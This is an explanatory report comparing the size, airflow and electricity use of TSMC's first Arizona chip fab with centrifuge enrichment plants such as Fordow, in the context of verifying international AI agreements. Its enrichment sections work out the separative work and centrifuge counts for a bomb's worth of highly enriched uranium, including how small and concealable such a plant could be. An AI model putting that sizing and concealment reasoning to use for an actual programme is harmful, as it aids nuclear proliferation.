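# The physical footprint of a leading-edge chip fab compared with a centrifuge enrichment plant

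## What a chip fab and an enrichment plant do

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on silicon wafers. A uranium enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from less than one per cent in natural uranium. Governments watch both for security reasons. Enriched uranium fuels most power reactors, and highly enriched uranium can be used to make bombs. The most advanced chips run phones and servers, but they also train and run the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which some researchers want states to restrain by agreement. Such an agreement would be hard to trust if one party could make chips in a secret fab. Nuclear inspectors have worried about secret enrichment plants for decades. How much of their experience applies to fabs depends on how large each kind of plant is, what it consumes and what it emits.

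### From wafer to chip

Logic chips do the calculating in a device, while memory chips store data. A leading-edge fab makes logic chips with the newest processes, those sold as 5 nanometres and below. The nanometre figure is a trade name for a generation of manufacturing and no longer matches the length of any part of the chip.

The fab starts with a blank wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. One machine lays down a thin film of metal or insulator. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a scanner projects the layer's pattern onto it. A developer dissolves part of the resist, and an etching machine removes the film wherever the resist is gone. Other machines fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, heat the wafer, polish it flat and rinse it. The cycle then repeats for the next layer. A finished chip has dozens of layers, so a wafer goes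 through many hundreds of steps and spends about three months in the building. The finest layers require scanners that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them.

Small failure rates compound over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps left 99.9% of the chips intact, only 37% would survive them all. The fab therefore keeps the wafers in a cleanroom, where filters constantly clean the air, and often rinses them in water with almost all impurities removed.

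A fab produces wafers, each carrying hundreds of chips, which other factories cut apart and package. Most of what the fab takes in leaves as used rinse water, spent chemicals and exhaust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) covers fluorinated greenhouse gases, waste containing PFAS (a family of very persistent fluorine compounds), and the water that the site treats for reuse. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one has about 60,000 unfinished wafers inside it at any time.

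### From uranium gas to enriched uranium

Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically alike, so an enrichment plant has to sort them by mass, which differs by little more than one per cent. The plant uses uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas at modest temperatures. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium.

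Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe the centrifuge as a hollow cylinder spinning at very high speed about its axis. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder against the wall. Once the gas settles, the proportion of light to heavy molecules is higher at the axis than at the wall, by a factor of

α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v² / 2RT]

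Here M₂ − M₁ is the difference in molecular weight, v the speed of the rotor wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At 500 metres a second and room temperature, the factor is about 1.16. A slow circulation of gas along the rotor increases the separation by carrying the light isotope towards the top and the heavy one towards the bottom, where separate pipes draw them off. A complete machine typically reaches a separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, pumps the gas through porous barriers and reaches no more than 1.004 per stage.

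A single centrifuge enriches uranium too little and handles too little gas to be useful, so engineers pipe many of them into a cascade. Machines connected in parallel form a stage and together handle more gas, while stages connected in series increase the enrichment. Going from natural uranium to 90% requires raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 1,250-fold. If each stage multiplies the ratio by 1.23, this takes about 35 stages, consistent with the 30 to 40 that Wood and colleagues give for even a first-generation machine.

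Two streams leave the cascade: the enriched product and the tails, which are the leftover depleted uranium. Very little else escapes, because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure and a leak lets air in rather than uranium out. The cascade also holds little material, only a few grams of gas per machine, and an operator can flush it in under an hour. A plant that has been making reactor fuel can therefore feed its own product back in and begin making weapons-grade uranium within days, using machines that look the same as before.

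### Separative work

The enrichment industry measures output in separative work units, or SWU. The unit has the dimension of mass (kilograms of uranium) and does not measure energy, although more separative work on a given machine does take more electricity. Its definition rests on a value function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

where x is the fraction of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of tails, the separative work is the total value of what comes out less the value of what went in:

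ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Take 25 kilograms of uranium at 90%. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, treats this as the amount that a first-generation implosion bomb requires. Suppose the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% of uranium-235 in the tails. No uranium-235 disappears on the way, so the feed has to be

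F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 5,456 kg

or about 5.5 tonnes of uranium, which weighs some 8 tonnes as hexafluoride. All but 25 kilograms of it ends up as tails. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, and therefore

ΔU = 25 × 1.758 + 5,431 × 5.771 − 5,456 × 4.869 ≈ 4,820 SWU

A kilogram of bomb material has a lower value than a kilogram of natural uranium because V increases with purity in either isotope, and natural uranium is already more than 99% uranium-238. Nearly all the gain in the sum comes from making five tonnes of tails slightly purer.

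An operator can reduce the enrichment work by using more uranium. Habib assumes tails of 0.32%, which wastes a little more uranium-235, and calculates a need for 5,900 kilograms of feed and 4,750 SWU. Starting with uranium that is already partly enriched saves far more work. With 4.4% enriched reactor fuel as feed and the same tails, the 25 kilograms need only 1,500 SWU, because the fuel plant has already done the other two-thirds of the work.

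The number of centrifuges needed depends on how much each one can produce. In theory, a machine's maximum output rises in proportion to its length and to the fourth power of its wall speed, but Wood and colleagues note that in practice it rises with something closer to the square of the speed. The strength of the rotor material limits the speed, so designers moved from aluminium to maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and then to carbon fibre. The table uses machine data from Habib and divides the example's 4,820 SWU by each machine's yearly output.

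| Centrifuge | Rotor | Wall speed (m/s) | SWU a year | Machines for 25 kg at 90% in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 (Pakistan) | Aluminium | 350 | 1–3 | 1,600–4,800 |
| P-2 (Pakistan) | Maraging steel | 500 | 5 | about 960 |
| Russian | Carbon fibre | 700 | 10 | about 480 |
| TC-12 (Urenco, western Europe) | Carbon fibre | 700 | 40 | about 120 |
| US design | Carbon fibre | 700 | 300 | about 16 |

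### The plants compared

The main example of a fab is the first one at TSMC's Phoenix site. TSMC is a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes over 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips, according to NIST's *TSMC Arizona*. The fab runs processes of the 4 and 5 nanometre generation, which are used to make chips for smartphones and high-performance computing. Volume production began in late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that by July 2026 the fab was still adding output and had begun to contribute to profits.

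The fab's capacity is uncertain because TSMC now gives only a figure of "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the whole campus. When TSMC (2020) announced the project, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. TSMC (2022) then put the first two fabs together at more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 25,000 a month each if they are equal. AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* gives the same figure as an outside estimate for a fab of this class. As a rough check, AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that Apple is getting 100 million chips a year from Arizona. If about 600 phone processors fit on a wafer, Apple alone uses some 14,000 wafers a month before allowing for defective chips, so a total of 20,000 to 25,000 is plausible.

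Many figures for "TSMC Arizona" cover more than one fab. NIST assessed three together, and TSMC already planned six before it announced more in July 2026. Only the first was producing by late 2026. The second building is complete, and Chen put the start of its equipment installation in the last quarter of the year.

Fordow, the main example of an enrichment plant, sits in tunnels under a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* describes two halls, each designed for eight cascades, with about 3,000 centrifuges in all. These are IR-1s, Iran's version of the P-1. Estimates of their output differ widely. At the 1 to 3 SWU a year in the table, a full Fordow would deliver between 3,000 and 9,000 SWU a year, and could make the 25 kilograms from natural uranium in six to nineteen months. The profile also cites a Federation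 of American Scientists calculation that 3,000 centrifuges would need 90 years to enrich one year's fuel for a large power reactor. Since Habib puts a year's fuel at about 110,000 SWU, that implies roughly 1,200 SWU a year for the whole plant, and four years for the 25 kilograms.

Fordow no longer works. Israel attacked it in June 2025, and on 21 June the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on it. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso found that satellite images from that November showed a largely dormant site, with soil still blocking the tunnel entrances. According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had still not entered any of the bombed sites by 19 November 2026, so nobody outside Iran has checked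 the damage from inside. This report therefore describes Fordow as Iran designed and built it.

The third plant is hypothetical. Habib used it to calculate how far away a detector could pick up the magnetic field of centrifuge motors. It has 1,000 P-2 centrifuges and makes 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% each year. It is useful because its size follows directly from the amount of material one bomb needs.

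### Whole plants and smallest useful plants

Comparing TSMC's whole Arizona fab with the whole Fordow enrichment plant shows how different two real sites are, but it mixes commercial and military scale. TSMC sized its fab to serve customers such as Apple. Fordow was far too small to supply a power reactor, which is one reason American officials suspected from the start that Iran meant it for weapons. A commercial enrichment plant is much bigger. The 110,000 SWU needed to fuel one reactor for a year would produce enough uranium enriched to 90% for more than twenty bombs.

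The other comparison is between the smallest plants of each kind that would matter strategically. For enrichment, the 25 kilograms are a natural threshold, and the plant needed to produce them can be much smaller than Habib's 1,000 centrifuges. The number falls to 300 if the operator starts from reactor fuel at 4.4%, and to about 160 if the operator also accepts tails that are 2% uranium-235, which raises the feed needed from 547 kilograms to 917. Chips have no such threshold, because how many are too many depends on how much computing power an agreement allows.

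The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose a whole fab used a hundred times as much of something as a whole enrichment plant. If a fab one-twentieth the size were enough to break an agreement, and its consumption fell in proportion, it would use only five times as much as the enrichment plant, and a watcher who had learned to look for something like the Arizona site would be looking for something too large. But consumption may well fall by less than that, because a fab needs at least one of every kind of tool however few wafers it runs, whereas a centrifuge plant can shrink one machine at a time.

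### Hidden plants and AI agreements

The comparison with nuclear plants comes from work on how states could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses nuclear verification as the model. States declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations on site. To find undeclared plants, inspectors rely largely on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, and then investigate the suspect sites. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of this system, but an earlier version that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Difficulties remain. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) concerns a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025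 and that inspectors have never seen.

Baker considers rules for AI that states would verify through mechanisms built into cutting-edge chips. A secret fab would undermine this verification because its owner could make chips without them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question of finding fabs. It lists ten methods, including remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data and inspections of chip factories. Customs records could show a country importing more AI chips than its declared sites need, but the paper notes that a country could get round this by making its own. It proposes remote sensing of "visual and thermal signatures" to detect undeclared production, but its detailed discussion is about data centres, whose processors give off heat that is hard to hide.

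Energy monitoring is less suited to fabs. Wasil and colleagues propose it only for data centres, where an analyst can estimate roughly how much computing a site does from how much electricity it receives. To use the same method on fabs, an analyst would first have to distinguish the fab from every other factory that draws as much electricity, and then estimate how many wafers it makes from its electricity use and perhaps its water use.

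## Buildings, floor area and cleanrooms

A wafer spends three months in a fab, nearly all of it on one floor, the cleanroom. The other floors supply the cleanroom with air, power, gases and liquids, and a cluster of other buildings supplies those floors. A centrifuge hall needs much less supporting infrastructure. Size comparisons therefore depend on which parts of each plant are counted, and published figures for fabs may refer to the cleanroom, the building or the whole site.

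### The four levels of a fab

Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a building 70 feet (21 metres) tall with only four levels. From top to bottom, these are a fan deck, the cleanroom, the subfab and a utility level. *Clean Spaces*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, describes nearly the same layout as typical of the industry.

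The fan deck holds the systems that clean the air and control its temperature and humidity. Fans push the air down through filters in the cleanroom ceiling. The ceiling structure also supports the lights, the rails on which wafers travel, and devices that neutralise static charge.

Intel's cleanroom has over 1,000 tools in one open hall, some of them two storeys tall. Intel can rearrange the hall when a new process needs different tools. Most fabs have a raised floor, through which air leaves and pipes and cables come up to the tools. Heavy and vibration-sensitive tools stand on their own pedestals.

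The tools also need vacuum pumps, transformers, power cabinets, chemical valve boxes and exhaust scrubbers. This equipment does not need the cleanest air, so it goes in the subfab, below the cleanroom. Intel's *A Sneak Peek at How Factories Work* (2023) reports that the D1X fab in Oregon has tens of thousands of these units supporting 1,200 tools. The D1X subfab covers nearly 700,000 square feet (65,000 square metres), or more than 50 square metres per tool. Technicians there wear hard hats and shoe covers but not full cleanroom suits, which makes repairs easier.

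The utility level, at the bottom, holds electrical panels, chillers, compressors and the mains, the large pipes and ducts that feed smaller ones in the subfab. A typical fab has more than 50 separate utilities, according to ASHRAE. This is partly why the building has several levels, since so many pipes and ducts could not all run through the room where the wafers are.

### The buildings around it

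The fab building cannot run without supporting structures. NIST names most of those at TSMC's Arizona site, and the table gives the purpose of each.

| Building or yard | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Gown Building | Staff put on cleanroom suits here; it also has offices |
| Warehouse | Stores materials and parts |
| Central Utility Plant | Supplies chilled water and other shared services |
| Electrical building | Distributes power from the grid |
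| Water Resource Center | Treats used water and returns some of it to the fab |
| Industrial reclamation plant | Will recycle most of the remaining wastewater from 2028 |
| Lorry chemical buildings | Receive liquid chemicals from tankers |
| Specialty gas building | Supplies the gases that deposit and etch films |
| Bulk gas plants | Supply common gases such as nitrogen |
| Hazardous Waste Building | Holds spent chemicals until a contractor removes them |
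| Backup generators | Provide emergency power from diesel |

Some of the support facilities are large plants in themselves. AZ Big Media, an Arizona business publisher, reported a tank at the Water Resource Center that holds 6 million gallons (about 23,000 cubic metres) and a nearby building with 11 cooling towers on its roof. Two outside companies are building the bulk gas plants at the western end of the site. The electricity supplier, Arizona Public Service, is to install the generators for the second fab.

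Intel's site at Chandler, also in the Phoenix area, follows the same pattern. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Intel Ocotillo* (2024) describes a water treatment plant and a separate brine plant there, alongside the three fabs it assesses. The treatment complex covers 12 acres (4.9 hectares), according to MobileSyrup, a technology news site. That is nearly a hundred times the floor area Habib gives for an entire small enrichment plant.

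The number of support buildings does not rise in proportion to the number of fabs. In Arizona, the Gown Building, the warehouse and the Water Resource Center each serve the first two fabs, and TSMC plans to build the reclamation plant in modules so that it can treat wastewater from three fabs. A company building a single fab would still need one of nearly everything in the table, although it could make most of them smaller.

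### Site, building and cleanroom

TSMC bought its 1,129 acres (457 hectares) of Arizona desert in December 2020. *TSMC's Ambitious Expansion Plans in Arizona* (Miller, 2026) reports that it acquired another 902 acres in early 2026. These purchases are a poor guide to how much land a fab needs, because TSMC was buying room for many fabs on cheap land and wanted a 2,500-foot buffer between the site and any homes. In Taiwan, where land is scarce, TSMC planned the first three phases of its Fab 18 on 42 hectares, or 14 hectares per phase. Each phase is in effect a complete fab. The older TSMC Fab 15 has two fab buildings and an office block on 18.4 hectares.

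Greg Jackson, TSMC's director of facilities, told AZ Big Media that the Arizona fab building is about the size of 13 football fields, which has become the usual description. An American football field covers 5,350 square metres with its end zones and 4,460 without them, so 13 fields cover about 70,000 or 58,000 square metres.

The smaller number matches the best available figure for the cleanroom. TSMC (2022) reported that each phase of Fab 18 in Taiwan has 58,000 square metres of cleanroom, about double that of a standard logic fab. According to NIST, TSMC is copying Fab 18 in Arizona as closely as the site and local rules permit. A TSMC statement in I-Connect007's *TSMC Arizona, U.S. Department of Commerce Announce up to US$6.6 Billion* likewise puts the cleanroom in each Arizona fab at about double the standard size. TSMC's newer Fab 22, also in Taiwan, has nearly as much per phase, at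 56,000 square metres (280,000 over five phases, according to SemiWiki). So 58,000 square metres is a sound estimate for the first Arizona fab, though it is based on Fab 18. Jackson may have meant the cleanroom when he mentioned football fields, but this makes little difference because the cleanroom fills most of one level.

On figures for two TSMC sites, the cleanroom takes up less than a fifth of a fab's total floor area. TSMC planned 950,000 square metres for the three phases of Fab 18, or about 317,000 each. *TSMC Arizona Fab*, by the market-research firm Blackridge Research, puts the Arizona building at 3.5 million square feet (325,000 square metres). Four levels as big as the cleanroom would account for 232,000 square metres of that, and offices and support buildings could make up the rest.

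### Why the cleanroom is so large

Floor area depends largely on the number of tools. Intel says a typical fab has 1,200. In TSMC's 58,000 square metres, each of those tools would have 48 square metres, including the aisles. In a standard fab of half the size, each would have 24. A centrifuge takes up about one square metre or less.

The tools also have to be close together. Wafers return to the same kinds of machine for layer after layer, so splitting the tools between distant buildings would mean carrying each wafer back and forth dozens of times. Within a fab, vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafers in sealed pods. Intel's *Press Kit* describes more than 27 miles (43 kilometres) of track and 1,700 vehicles at one Oregon fab.

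Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026) reports, citing a TSMC video, that around 700 pods move about the Arizona fab. The total must be higher, because a pod holds 25 wafers and a fab with 60,000 unfinished wafers needs at least 2,400 pods. The 700 may be the number moving at one time, with the rest waiting at tools or in storage, which also takes up space.

Limiting vibration makes the building heavier. A scanner has to place each pattern within a few nanometres of the one beneath it, and a vibrating floor would blur the pattern. *Environmental Vibration Criteria*, from the precision optical equipment maker Newport, gives design goals for fab floors of 125 to 250 microinches a second, or about 3 to 6 micrometres a second. The distance the floor moves is that speed divided by 2π times the frequency, so a floor that vibrates ten times a second at the looser limit moves by only about a tenth of a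 micrometre. Intel uses extra-thick concrete and steel under the half of the building where the scanners stand.

The scanners are also very heavy. Windows Central's *Inside Intel's Fab 52* reports that one EUV scanner fills three Boeing 747 freighters, and that Intel built travelling cranes into the ceiling to assemble and maintain such machines. The room has to be tall and strong enough for the scanners and the cranes.

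### How much air a cleanroom moves

Cleanrooms differ from other large halls mainly in their air. The international standard sorts them into classes by the number of particles it permits in each cubic metre:

C = 10ᴺ × (0.1/D)²·⁰⁸

Here N is the class, D is the particle size in micrometres, and C is the number of particles of that size or larger. Most newer semiconductor cleanrooms are class 5 or cleaner, according to ASHRAE. Class 5 permits about 3,500 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air, and each step up in class number permits ten times as many.

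Filters can make the incoming air almost perfectly clean, but people and machines inside keep shedding particles, so the fans have to keep sweeping them away. According to Intel, air comes down through the ceiling, passes through the perforated floor into the subfab, moves sideways and rises to the fan deck, where filters clean it again.

The volume of air in the room is its area times its height. Intel's 21 metres over four levels average a little over 5 metres per level, so 5 metres is a reasonable assumption for the height:

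V = 58,000 m² × 5 m = 290,000 m³

A common design for very clean rooms changes the air 200 times an hour. The airflow is then

Q = 290,000 × 200 / 3,600 ≈ 16,100 m³/s

Spread over the whole floor, this is a gentle downward drift of 0.28 metres a second. The power of the fans depends on the airflow, the pressure they have to overcome and their efficiency:

P = Q × Δp / η

TSMC has redesigned its ceiling fans and raised their efficiency from 55% to just over 60%. The pressure drop Δp is the least certain input. Assuming 200 pascals for the filters, the cooling coils and the floor gives

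P = 16,100 × 200 / 0.60 ≈ 5.4 million watts

or 5.4 megawatts, which is 93 watts per square metre of cleanroom. Xu and Wang (2007), in *Demonstration of Advanced Filtration Technologies*, give a normal range of 100 to 300 watts per square metre for ceiling fans. At Arizona's size that would be 6 to 17 megawatts. Their figures are nearly twenty years old, and fans have improved since, so a result just under the bottom of the range is believable.

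Judging by the number of fans, the true figure could be lower still. TSMC has adopted the new design for about 44,000 fans in five phases, one of them at a packaging plant, or roughly 8,800 per phase. *Semiconductor Manufacturer Improves Efficiency with ULPA Filter*, a case study from the filter maker AAF, describes a new American fab with 5,800 fan units, each four feet square. If each TSMC fan sits in a unit of that size, the 8,800 would cover about 13,000 square metres, less than a quarter of the ceiling. ASHRAE mentions about 90 feet a minute (0.46 metres a second) as an upper speed for air leaving a wall of filters. At that speed the units would move 6,000 cubic metres a second, for which the same formula gives 2 megawatts.

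The count may leave out fans that TSMC did not replace, but the air probably changes fewer than 200 times an hour. Because the pods protect the wafers, the air around them can be somewhat dirtier, and ASHRAE notes that the industry's roadmap recommends only class 6 where people work. Measurements in working cleanrooms have also found lower airflows than the traditional rules of thumb suggest. A range of 2 to 5 megawatts seems fair, which is only a few per cent of what the whole fab draws but 10 to 25 times the 200 kilowatts that Habib gives for a complete small enrichment plant.

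Machinery on the roof keeps adding fresh air to the air that recirculates through the cleanroom. This replaces the air expelled with fumes from the tools and keeps the room at a slightly higher pressure than its surroundings, so that dust does not leak in. At ASHRAE's usual rates of 3 to 6 cubic feet a minute for each square foot of cleanroom, the Arizona site would need between 900 and 1,800 cubic metres of outside air a second, enough to replace the entire volume of the room every three to five and a half minutes. The fab has to filter all of this air, control its humidity and bring it to a temperature that may vary by only about one degree Celsius in the most critical areas, in a city where summer days often pass 40 degrees.

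### Centrifuge halls

The Habib plant, with 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, has an area of about 500 square metres. The figure comes from aerial views of existing plants, which suggest that a plant with P-2 machines delivers 10 SWU a year per square metre. Each machine delivers 5 SWU a year, so it takes up half a square metre.

Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, allows one square metre per centrifuge, twice as much as Habib. It bases this on the spacing at Iran's Natanz plant and estimates that the 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow need about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square metres), roughly the area of two ice-hockey rinks. At the same spacing, Habib's plant would need 1,000 square metres instead of 500, which is still smaller than one rink.

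Natanz is far bigger than Fordow. Iran originally planned to install about 50,000 centrifuges in the underground halls there. At one square metre each, they would take up 50,000 square metres of floor, not much less than the Arizona cleanroom. Iran never filled the halls. Iran Watch counts about 18,000 centrifuges operating at Fordow and two plants at Natanz in May 2025, just before the attacks. Since Fordow had room for only about 3,000, at least 15,000 of these were at Natanz.

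All these areas cover only the floor on which the centrifuges stand. A working plant also needs space to heat the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, to collect the product and tails, and to house the electrical equipment that raises the frequency of the motors' power supply. Fordow also has access tunnels. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout*, laid a plan from Iran's nuclear archive over satellite images. The plan matched the tunnel entrances and showed the main centrifuge hall running parallel to the mountain ridge. The excavation must be considerably larger than 3,000 square metres, and the fenced area above it must be larger still.

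The fab's cleanroom is 116 times as large as Habib's 500-square-metre centrifuge floor. Dividing TSMC's original 1,129-acre site by the same floor area gives a ratio of about 9,000, but that is misleading because the site includes desert and car parks, while the centrifuge floor is filled with machines.

Floor area is also a poor guide to how much a plant can enrich. Iran Watch estimates that an IR-1 centrifuge actually produces 0.8 SWU a year, so Fordow would produce about 2,400 SWU a year if filled with them. It also describes a hypothetical secret site of the same size with 3,132 of Iran's newer machines, which could produce about 14,300 SWU a year, roughly six times as much.

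### Why centrifuges fit in ordinary halls

A fab needs a cleanroom because a single particle in the wrong place on an exposed wafer can ruin a chip. In an enrichment plant, uranium hexafluoride stays inside sealed machines and pipes throughout the cascade, so dust in the hall never touches it. The seals must also keep air out because moisture reacts with the gas, but filtering the air in the hall would not remove the moisture. Workers need clean conditions to assemble and balance the rotors, which they can do in a workshop elsewhere.

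A centrifuge hall needs a firm floor, cooling, electricity and protection from strong shocks, which can wreck spinning rotors. It does not need a fan deck, a perforated floor or a subfab full of pumps. A P-2 centrifuge is about a metre long and fits under an ordinary ceiling, but the American design that Habib lists is 12 metres long and requires a tall building. A country that wanted to hide a plant could choose the shorter machines and put them in an existing warehouse or a tunnel.

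Unlike a fab, an enrichment plant can also be split between sites without losing output. Iran's cascades have about 174 machines, enough to fill one small hall, and pipes carry the gas only between machines in the same cascade. Iran Watch estimates that one site with 1,044 of the newer centrifuges would take 1,535 days to turn natural uranium into fuel for five bombs. Two such sites working at the same time would take 768 days, the same as one site with twice as many machines. If an enemy found and bombed one site, the other could keep running.

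### Floor area compared

Each ratio in the table is the 58,000 square metres of cleanroom in one Arizona fab divided by the centrifuge floor area of an enrichment plant. The areas exclude land, tunnels, subfabs and support buildings for both the fab and the plants. Two rows use Habib's figures for other cases. One is a set of 160 centrifuges that start from reactor fuel and make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. The other is a plant with P-2 centrifuges that could supply a large power reactor.

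The ratio of production floor area depends on what the enrichment plant is for. A plant on the scale Iran planned at Natanz would have nearly as much production floor as a leading-edge fab. The fab would still be the larger building in every case, because its cleanroom takes up less than a fifth of its total floor area.

| Enrichment plant | Centrifuges | Centrifuge floor (m²) | Fab cleanroom ÷ centrifuge floor |
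|---|---|---|---|
| One bomb a year, from reactor fuel | 160 | 80 | 725 |
| One bomb a year, from natural uranium (Habib) | 1,000 | 500 | 116 |
| The same plant at Iran's spacing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 58 |
| Fordow | 3,000 | 3,000 | 19 |
| Fuel for one large power reactor | 22,000 | 11,000 | 5 |
| Natanz as planned | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1.2 |

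## Electricity and waste heat

The cleanroom of the first Arizona fab covers 116 times the floor area of Habib's small centrifuge plant, but the fab uses about 600 times as much electricity. The fab averages about 2 kilowatts per square metre of production floor, and the centrifuge plant about 0.4. People usually quote 200 megawatts for the fab, which is higher than the average used here and probably measures something other than average power.

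### The first Arizona fab

NIST expects each of the three Phoenix fabs it assessed to use 2.85 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a day at full production, an average of 119 megawatts per fab. It based this figure on observations of Fab 18 in Taiwan and calls its estimates conservative. It uses the same figure for all three fabs, although it expects each to need 20% more water than the one before. The 119 megawatts is therefore better read as typical of the design than as a forecast for one building.

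The 200-megawatt figure comes from the electricity supplier, Arizona Public Service (APS). Before production began, Phoenix Business Journal's *Utility company makes progress on infrastructure for Taiwan Semiconductor project* reported APS's statement that the first phase would need about that much. The article does not specify whether this is a peak, an average or a contracted amount, but it contains two clues.

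APS compared the fab's electricity demand with that of nearly 30,000 homes, which works out at 6.7 kilowatts per home. An Arizona home averages about 1.5 kilowatts over the year, but it can draw several times that on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on. APS was evidently referring to the capacity it had to provide.

The other clue is the fab's tariff, which requires a load factor of at least 92%. The load factor is average demand divided by peak demand. If the fab averages 119 megawatts, its peak can be no more than

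119 / 0.92 ≈ 129 MW

If the peak were 200 megawatts, the average would have to be at least 184, which is 55% more than NIST expects. The 200 megawatts is most likely the capacity APS planned for, including a margin. Some of it may be for suppliers, since APS built the infrastructure to serve them too.

TSMC's purchases of renewable electricity provide a rough check on the Arizona fab's electricity use. The *2025 Sustainability Report* puts purchases for overseas sites at 2,800 GWh in 2025, up from 1,010 GWh in 2021. These purchases cover all of TSMC's overseas electricity use, so its average overseas power use rose by 204 megawatts. A new fab in Japan accounts for part of the increase, so Arizona must have averaged well under 200 megawatts in its first year of volume production. But the fab was still adding output, so this figure does not show how much it will use at full capacity.

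A newer fab might well average 200 megawatts. Reccessary's *Is TSMC an effective environmental steward for Taiwan?* calculates that three TSMC factories in Kaohsiung use 5.5 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, or an average of 209 megawatts each. Reccessary presents this as current consumption, but it is more likely a projection for full operation, because TSMC lists the first two phases there as still qualifying for production in 2025.

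A fab also draws a lot of power before it sells any chips. NIST records that TSMC Arizona bought renewable energy certificates for about 296 GWh for 2023, more than a year before volume production. If these matched the site's electricity use, the site drew an average of 34 megawatts. TSMC also uses certificates to offset other emissions, so the site's actual use may have been lower.

Supplying the fab required work on the high-voltage grid. APS's *Biscuit Flats Project* describes moving three to four miles of a 500 and 230 kilovolt line about half a mile north, expanding one planned substation and adding another. TSMC requested and paid for the move because overhead lines can disturb its manufacturing. Magnetic fields from such lines can, for example, deflect the electron beams in measuring tools.

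The load is still modest for a large utility. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2025) lists a peak of 8,631 megawatts for APS on 7 August 2025, and 119 megawatts would be 1.4% of that. Six such fabs would come to about 8%. The site's solar panels, which shade some 4,000 parking spaces, make little difference. Their peak output is 14.6 megawatts, but they average about 2 megawatts, judging by the rise in TSMC's own generation in 2025.

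### Energy per wafer

At 2.85 GWh a day, a fab uses about 87 GWh a month. If it starts 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month, each wafer takes 3,500 to 4,300 kWh. The market-research firm Industrial Info gives a wider range of 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month for the Arizona fab. At 30,000, each wafer would take 2,900 kWh. The low end of that range is less useful here because NIST's figure is for a fab at full production.

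TSMC reports a company-wide average of 34.7 kWh of electricity per mask layer in 2025, where a mask layer is one patterned layer on one 300-millimetre wafer. If a 5-nanometre wafer has about 80 mask layers, it takes about 2,800 kWh at that average. TSMC does not publish electricity use per wafer for each process. Chao, in *TSMC’s renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan’s AI chip advantage at risk*, urges the company to set electricity targets for each process.

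TSMC's carbon footprints allow another estimate. In 2025 a 5-nanometre wafer was responsible for 1,702 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. According to TSMC's *2024 Sustainability Report*, manufacturing accounts for 84% of a wafer's footprint and raw materials for the rest. Electricity accounts for 84% of TSMC's manufacturing emissions. TSMC assumes 0.474 kilograms of emissions per kWh in Taiwan, except for the 11.4% of its supply there that is renewable. The electricity per wafer is then

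E = 1,702 × 0.84 × 0.84 / (0.474 × 0.886) ≈ 2,900 kWh

The same calculation gives 3,500 kWh for a 3-nanometre wafer and 1,400 kWh for the older processes between 16 and 90 nanometres. It assumes that electricity makes up the same share of the footprint in every process, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The three methods still agree fairly well, and 3,000 to 4,000 kWh is a reasonable range for a current leading-edge wafer. With 600 phone processors on a wafer, that is 5 to 7 kWh per processor.

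Energy per wafer depends heavily on how busy the fabs are, because a fab has to keep its air clean, its pumps running and its furnaces hot however few wafers it processes. Between 2022 and 2023, TSMC's electricity use rose by 10%, while its use per mask layer rose from 27.7 to 40.5 kWh. Together, these figures imply that output fell by about a quarter. TSMC blames the larger footprints of its older processes in 2023 on that year's downturn, which left capacity idle. New fabs that were not yet producing much probably added to the effect.

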